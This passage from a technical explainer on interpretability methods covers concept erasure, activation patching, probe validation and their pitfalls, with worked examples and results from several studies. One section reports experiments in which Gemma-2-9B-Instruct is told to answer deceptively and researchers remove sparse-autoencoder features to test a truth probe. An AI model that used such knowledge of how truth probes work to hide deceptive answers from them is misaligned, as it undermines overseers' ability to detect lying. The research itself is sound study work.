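The restoration control is less convincing, because adding gold labels can repair damage to a feature the network does use, as the example with the six people shows. With the labels added, accuracy rose to about 97 per cent for both newer methods, above the original 94. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues treat this as evidence that only the target property was missing.

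They report that the labels raised accuracy by more than 95 points, which greatly overstates their effect. The erased models started below 2 per cent only because these gains were measured with an altered output stage. In the main test, the same erased activations had given 65 to 90 per cent accuracy.

### Properties that the task cannot be separated from

Better erasers reduce accidental damage, but they cannot avoid all damage when the property correlates with the task. In the example, two of the three men are surgeons and two of the three women are nurses. Suppose a profession score is higher for surgeons, and men and women in the same profession have the same average score. The average for all men would still be higher than the average for all women, because more of the men are surgeons. The eraser has to make these two overall averages equal, so it has to push apart the scores of men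 and women in the same profession.

In the last column of the table, the male surgeons have first numbers of 0.81 and 0.49, while the female surgeon has 1.30. Anyone who knows that a person is a surgeon can therefore still read their gender from the edited activation.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. If a property is correlated with a task label, any edit that hides the property from linear probes both in the whole population and within each task class also destroys the linear signal for the task. This applies to LEACE and to SPLINCE, an eraser designed to preserve the covariance between the activations and the task label.

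One study measured how much erasing a property can harm performance on a correlated task, using chest X-ray models. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of the others. After LEACE erased the chest-tube property, the AUROC of a retrained linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

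He and colleagues then modified LEACE to compare images with and without a tube only among patients with the same diagnosis, and to remove the differences that remain. The classifier's AUROC was then 0.865, a recovery of about three quarters of the loss. A nonlinear classifier could still detect tubes within each diagnosis about equally well after either edit, so the additional loss from ordinary LEACE did not make tubes any harder to detect within a diagnosis. In the example with the six people, comparing only surgeons with surgeons gives the direction (0, 1), which encodes only gender, and removing it leaves profession unchanged.

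He and colleagues retrained their classifiers, whereas amnesic probing keeps the network frozen, so their figures measure what information is available, not what a network uses. But in amnesic probing too, a fall in performance after ordinary LEACE can reflect only the correlation between the task and the property. Erasing within task classes would give a fairer test, but it needs labels for both the task and the property, and enough examples of each combination. Only about 170 of the 19,237 X-rays had a tube without a collapsed lung.

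Some properties are too closely tied to other information to be erased on their own. To remove every trace of part of speech, an eraser would have to make BERT's activation for "the" indistinguishable from its activations for nouns and verbs, so BERT could no longer recognise the word.

### What linear erasers leave behind

LEACE hides a property only from linear probes. In the earlier example with "good", "bad" and "not", the two phrases that are praise have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other two have (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs average (0.5, 0.5). Since the class means are already equal, LEACE would leave these activations unchanged, and a later layer could still compute whether the phrase is praise.

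Nonlinear traces are also common in practice. On gendered word vectors, a small nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6 per cent accuracy after mean projection and 85.0 after INLP. In image models, He and colleagues erased attributes such as "smiling" from the activations for celebrity photographs. On new images, linear classifiers had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 after LEACE, but nonlinear ones still reached 0.86 to 0.90.

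Linear erasure can leave nonlinear information about a property, and later layers may recover the property from it. This weakens negative results in particular. However, networks seem to store many features linearly, so linear erasure may remove the form of the property that the network normally uses. Belrose and colleagues make this argument, but only to suggest that nonlinear methods may be unnecessary.

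Their more practical reply is concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so the procedure cannot compute every edit from the original network. Instead, it works from the first layer to the last. At each layer it computes a LEACE edit, applies it, and runs the edited activations through the next layer. If a layer rebuilds the property in linear form, the next edit removes it again.

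Belrose and colleagues used this to erase part-of-speech information from language models. The table shows the loss for some of these models in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column shows the loss for a predictor that uses only each token's overall frequency.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
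| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Random removal had almost no effect, while scrubbing part of speech greatly increased the loss. Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. It does suggest that the models rely on the erased directions, but the size of the increase is hard to attribute to missing grammar alone. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still have predicted common tokens more often than rare ones. Scrubbing must also have done other damage, probably because the edits at successive layers produced activations that the network had never learned to process.

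Nonlinear erasers would remove more, and researchers proposed several in 2026. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) introduces a method that reduces the overall statistical dependence between activations and the property. It finds that erasure loses less of the useful information in more capable language models, whose activations separate different properties better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes earlier linear methods as having proofs but erasing incompletely, and earlier nonlinear methods as erasing more without a guarantee. It offers a nonlinear method whose guarantees depend on conditions about the whole population of activations. *MUtE* (2026) still calls general nonlinear erasure an open challenge.

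Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the property in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it. Trained networks are unlikely to encrypt parts of speech, so the conjecture is more about what erasure can guarantee than about how language models behave. Stronger erasure is also a problem for amnesic probing, because it removes more of the correlated information that the network needs.

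### Activations the network has never met

A network can also fail after an erasure because the edited activation is unlike those it was trained on. In the example with the six people, the gender number is always at least 1 or at most −1, but after mean projection it is always close to zero. A later layer trained on the original activations might respond arbitrarily to such a value. The error would then come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of gender information.

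The random-direction control is meant to account for general damage of this kind, but it usually changes the activations less than erasure does. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine between activations before and after each edit, with the word masked. The average cosine was 0.97 to 0.99 after removing between 12 and 45 random directions. When they removed the same number of directions to erase a property, it was 0.86 to 0.93 for LEACE and 0.78 to 0.88 for mean projection. A fairer control would remove random directions until the activations had changed as much as they do under erasure.

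The size of the edit matters. In the scrubbing experiment, Belrose and colleagues also tried an older eraser that provides the same linear guarantee but ignores correlations between the numbers in the activation and lacks LEACE's constant term. It increased LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. They note that they would have overestimated the effect of part of speech if they had used only the older method. LEACE may overestimate it too, because even the smallest linear edit may make the activations unrealistic.

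Kumar and colleagues propose a check that would expose several of these problems, which is to apply the same eraser to a classifier trained to ignore the property. Any fall in that classifier's performance comes from correlated features or unfamiliar activations, so a similar fall in the network under study would not be evidence that the network uses the property. The check needs training data in which the property stays constant. Such data is easy to collect for negation or verb tense but not for part of speech, because ordinary text mixes nouns with other words.

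## Other ways to test whether a property is used

Erasing a property can make a network do worse, but so can many kinds of general damage. A more demanding test changes the property to another value and checks whether the output changes to match. For example, BERT completes "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door" with "locks" rather than "lock". If it uses the subject's number encoded in the activation, changing that number from singular to plural should make it prefer "lock". General damage would be unlikely to have such a specific effect across many sentences.

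### Patching an activation along a probe direction

Activation patching copies activity from one run of a network into another. To patch along a probe's direction, researchers run the network on two inputs, measure the position of each activation along the weight vector w, and give the first activation the second one's position. If h is the activation to edit and h* comes from the other input, the result is

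h′ = h + [(w·h* − w·h) / (w·w)] w

In the earlier example of erasure, with w = (3, 4) and b = −7, w·h was 10 for the noun at (2, 1) and 5 for the verb at (−1, 2). Giving the noun the verb's position produces

h′ = (2, 1) + [(5 − 10)/25] (3, 4) = (1.4, 0.2)

The probe gives this activation a score of −2, the same as the verb's. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on (1.4, 0.2) and checks whether the network now treats the word as a verb.

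The patch changes the activation only along w. The second probe in that example, with weights (4, −3), still gives the noun a score of 5, far from the verb's −10, so the first probe classifies the patched activation as a verb while the second classifies it as a noun. A network that relied on the second direction would not change its output, even though it uses the property.

### Necessary and sufficient

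Erasing a property tests whether it is necessary for an output, while a swap tests whether changing it is sufficient to change the output. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a network answers "yes" if feature a or feature c is present. Adding a is sufficient for a "yes", but removing a makes no difference when c is present. If the network instead needs both features to answer "yes", removing a prevents every "yes", but adding a has no effect when c is absent.

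The network uses a in both cases, but each test detects this only on some inputs. Researchers therefore need to run both tests on varied inputs before concluding that a property has no effect.

### Measuring whether an edit worked

To interpret a network's response to an edit, researchers also need to know whether the edit changed the intended property and left others alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared six editing methods on BERT's choice of verb forms. The target property was the subject's number (singular or plural). The edits were supposed to leave unchanged the number of a non-subject noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in the example.

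They judged the edits with validation probes, which they trained on different sentences from those used to train the probes that guided the edits. They also balanced the validation data so that the two nouns' numbers were independent and a probe could not predict one from the other. The validation probes for BERT's final layer identified the subject's number with 99.4 per cent accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4 per cent.

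Completeness measures how close a validation probe's probabilities are to the intended ones. For a property with two values, let p be the probability that the probe gives to one of them after the edit. A swap to that value should make p equal to 1, and an erasure should make it 0.5:

completeness of a swap = p

completeness of an erasure = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

If p is 0.8, the completeness is 0.8 for a swap but only 0.4 for an erasure.

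Intervention selectivity measures how little the edit changes the probe's probabilities for the other property:

selectivity = 1 − (change in probability) / (largest possible change)

For example, if the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.7, and selectivity is about 0.71. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, or 2CS/(C + S). It is low if either score is low, so an edit that changes nothing gets a low reliability score even though it is perfectly selective.

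Two of the six methods were linear erasers, INLP and the similar RLACE. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers for a swap, by pushing each activation to the other side of their boundaries. The remaining three (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) train a nonlinear probe and slightly change the numbers in the activation to make that probe predict the other value. These are the scores for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

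| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

For every method, making the edit stronger eventually reduced its selectivity. The nonlinear swaps had the highest reliability in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two erasers had the lowest in nearly all layers.

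The gap between AlterRep and INLP is striking because both use the same classifiers. Canby and her colleagues attribute it to erasure producing activations that correspond to no real sentence. English has sentences with plural subjects, but none in which "boy" has no number, so the validation probes never saw anything like an erased activation during training.

That explanation also makes the erasers' scores harder to interpret, because completeness depends on how confident the probe is, not on whether it is right. INLP's score of 0.33 means the probe still gave one value a probability of about 83 per cent on average. Suppose an eraser made all activations identical, and the probe gave "singular" a probability of 83 per cent every time. The eraser's completeness would be about 0.33, although no information about number remained. Training a new validation probe on the erased activations would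 show how much information was left. The low scores are a good reason to be cautious about erasure experiments, but they don't prove that the erasers failed to remove the property.

### A probe direction that controls BERT's verbs

Canby and colleagues also passed the edited final-layer activations to BERT's output stage. Before any edit, BERT ranked the correct verb form above the wrong one in 98.62 per cent of sentences. After AlterRep swapped the subject's number, BERT ranked the wrong form higher in nearly all sentences for most of the edit strengths they tried.

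This is much stronger evidence of use than an ordinary fall in accuracy. If the edit had only destroyed the information about number, BERT would have picked between the two verb forms at random and been right about half the time. Accuracy near zero means its choices followed the new value. The swap also partly changed the number of the preceding noun, but that noun should not affect the verb, so a partial change to it is unlikely to explain why nearly every verb changed.

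The result applies only to the final layer, where a direct link between probe and output is most likely because training shapes this layer so that the output stage can easily pick the right word. A large enough push along any direction that the output stage responds to could also change the verb, so comparing the result with equally large pushes in other directions would strengthen the evidence. The edits to Othello-GPT that changed a disc's owner had a similarly specific effect on a less direct output, because the network had to compute which moves were legal on the altered board.

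### Splitting a truth probe into features

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, only parts of it may be responsible. Tiwari and colleagues tested this for their truth probe with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, and a number fᵢ gives its strength in a particular activation:

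h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The probe's score then splits into one contribution per feature:

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

A feature can therefore align closely with the probe's direction and still contribute little. If w·d is 0.9 but the feature's strength is only 0.1, its contribution is 0.09, whereas a feature with a w·d of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5.

The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in several ways, removed 16 at a time from layer 20, and counted how many answers changed. One ranking used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in a feature's strength would shift the model between "True" and "False".

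| How they chose the 16 features | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both the direction and gradient rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the answer only about a third as often as removing those chosen with strength taken into account. The size of the edit doesn't explain this weak effect, because removing the closest features took away 13.9 per cent of the activation's length, while removing the features high in both rankings took away only 5.7 per cent and changed twice as many answers.

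The title *Decodability is Not Causality* suggests a sharper separation between the two than these results show. The researchers selected the most effective features using only the probe's score and the features' strengths, not the model's answers. Those features also changed the probe's score the most. In a separate test, removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so 16 features had nearly the same effect as the whole direction. As Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge, the probe was therefore a reasonable guide to what the model used, provided that the ranking took account of how strongly each feature was present.

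It is less clear that the model uses these features to represent truth. In a run on 800 statements, removing the features that were high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 in the other direction. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, so about 74 of the 90 changed answers had been correct. The features evidently pushed the model towards "True", particularly on true statements. Swapping their values between true and false statements would better test whether they represent truth, because the answers should move in both directions.

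Tiwari and colleagues left logistic regression out of this analysis because its top features depended on the L2 penalty. They compared the top 30 features of an unpenalised probe with those of penalised ones, measuring overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists. The overlap was 0.62 at C = 1, 0.43 at C = 0.1 and 0.07 at C = 0.01, although training accuracy never fell below 98 per cent. Reports of which features such a probe relies on should therefore include the penalty.

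Wang, Mallinar and colleagues try to measure use without editing the model. They calculate how much of the training loss's sensitivity lies along a probe's directions, compared with random directions and a control probe's directions. For parts of speech in an early layer of Pythia-1B, this sensitivity peaked early in training and then fell, while the probe's selectivity stayed high. The measure can suggest when a readable property matters most to the model's predictions. But it relies on gradients, which describe only the effects of very small changes, and in Gemma the largest feature gradients were poor predictors of what happened when researchers removed those features.

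### Readable in every layer, important in a few

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports perfect probe accuracy at every layer of Chameleon-7B, so the accuracy did not indicate where an edit would have the most effect. But the probe and the edit concerned different properties, so this result does not fully separate whether a property is readable from whether it is used.

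The probe had to distinguish navigation puzzles from Boolean logic puzzles. Navigation puzzles contain words such as "left" and "forward", and logic puzzles contain words such as "True" and "and", so a probe could tell them apart by vocabulary in any layer. The edit instead removed the direction from the average image token to the average text token. At layer 5, this lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logic puzzles by 5.6. The same edit lowered navigation accuracy by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, and by no more than 6 at any layer before layer 5.

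A fairer comparison uses a probe whose only input is the activation's position along the edited direction. This probe was also 100 per cent accurate at layer 5, so the direction was readable where it mattered most. But the probe averaged 98 per cent in layers 7 to 15, and its accuracy would not have identified layer 5 as the most important.

The paper has a better example of the difference between what a probe can read and what the model uses, from probes trained only on navigation puzzles. At layer 5, a probe on the full activation predicted whether the route ended ahead of or behind its starting point with 84 per cent accuracy, while always guessing the more common answer would have given 67 per cent. The edited direction predicted such properties only weakly, but removing it greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

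That fall in accuracy may also have causes other than a loss of spatial information. Chameleon-7B scored 42.0 per cent before the edit and 14.4 after it. The puzzles ask whether a route returns to its starting point, so a model that had lost only its spatial information but still answered "yes" or "no" should be right about half of the time. The edit may have made the model give invalid answers or favour the wrong ones, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether this happened or the model lost spatial information. Tiwari and colleagues avoided the problem of invalid answers by checking that every answer was still "True" or "False".

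### Answers that a probe can read but the model does not give

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked nine language models about stories that contradict common knowledge, such as one stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. For each model, linear probes trained on ordinary causal questions recovered the answer the story supports at least 96.9 per cent of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35.0 to 52.5 per cent of the time.

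To test whether Qwen2.5-7B used this information, they paired each question with one that reversed cause and effect, and found the direction along which the paired activations differed most. This direction came from the paired differences and not from the probe's weights. They then made three edits after the model's last layer:

- **Erasing the direction** reduced the difference between the model's outputs for paired questions by 96 per cent. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.
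- **Changing the position along the direction** moved accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.
- **Replacing the whole activation** with one from an ordinary question that the model had answered correctly fixed 24 of 42 wrong answers, compared with 13 for activations from random questions.

Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction to compare the paired questions, but that changing it alone is not enough to control the answer. The three edits are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Erasing the direction in which two activations differ most will naturally make their outputs more similar. LEACE, which hides the answer from linear probes, reduced the difference by only 22 per cent, so much of what the first edit removed may not have been the answer.

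The second edit moved activations to the average position for ordinary questions rather than reversing the causal direction. That position was only about half a standard deviation from the average for questions that contradict common knowledge. Larger pushes had no detectable effect either, but with 80 questions the experiment could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 10 points.

The third edit copies the whole activation after the last layer. The model computes its yes-or-no answer from that activation alone, so the edit always copies the other question's answer and cannot test what the activation represents. The 24 successes are the cases in which that answer was also correct for the new question. Replacing the activation at an earlier layer would have been more informative, because later layers would still have had to combine it with the rest of the story.

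The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's also depends on the questions. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label partly coincided with the format of the question. On a set of questions designed to separate causation from correlation, neither the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model nor a probe on it made any mistakes, so there was no gap.

Changing the wording of the question gives better evidence that the information can reach the output. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3 per cent of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 98.8 per cent when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. The correct arrow was apparently always A, but a preference for A is unlikely to explain the result, because the model scored only about 38 per cent on a differently worded question where A was also always correct. This shows that the model can use information about what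 caused what in the story in some formats, but not that it uses the direction Ding and Zhang edited.

### Redundant copies and idle pathways

A network can use a property and still not respond to an edit if it has a second copy of that property. Suppose two numbers in an activation, h₁ and h₂, both encode whether the subject is singular (+1) or plural (−1), and the network chooses a singular verb if h₁ + 2h₂ is positive. For a singular subject, this sum is 3. Setting h₁ to 0 reduces it to 2, and changing h₁ to −1 reduces it to 1, so the verb stays singular. Changing both numbers to −1 gives −3 and changes the verb. To rule out redundancy, researchers need to edit all the places where they can read the property, or edit one after disabling the others.

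*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking* suggests that Emu3, another model for text and images, has redundant copies of spatial information, but the evidence is weak. Edits to the early layers and edits to the late layers lowered accuracy in similar patterns across tasks, with a correlation of 0.97. If the copies were interchangeable, however, removing either one alone should have done little harm. The selective effect in the late layers also disappeared when the researchers used real photographs instead of random image tokens to find the direction. Redundancy remains a reasonable explanation for other null results.

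The opposite error is to find an effect that depends on a pathway the network does not normally use for the property. Suppose h₁ is +1 for singular and −1 for plural, but later layers ignore it. They respond only to h₂, which is 0 for every ordinary input. Singular subjects then have the activation (1, 0) and plural ones (−1, 0). A researcher who patches the plural value into the singular activation along the direction (1, 1) gets

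(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The patch changes h₂ from 0 to −1, so the output may change. Such a change wouldn't show that the network uses the subject's number, because h₂ normally carries no information about it. Researchers call this kind of result an interpretability illusion. Erasing along the same direction has a similar problem because it also changes h₂, turning (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5).

Replacing the whole activation exposes the error in this example, because the singular activation becomes (−1, 0), h₂ stays at 0 and the output does not change. If a patch along one direction has a large effect but a full replacement has none, the patch has probably activated an idle pathway. A full replacement can also have no effect because there are copies elsewhere in the model, so researchers should check how the activation normally varies along the part of the direction that later layers respond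 to.

Most directions in a large network will have some component that the next computation ignores, and this alone doesn't make a direction misleading. It is misleading if the remaining component doesn't vary with the property on ordinary inputs. If h₂ were usually slightly positive for singular subjects and slightly negative for plural ones, the patch would exaggerate a real effect.

A probe with an L2 penalty would avoid the error in the example. It would give h₂ no weight, because h₂ never varies in the training data. This error is more likely when researchers choose a direction for its effect on the output, because the search can favour directions that include an idle component.
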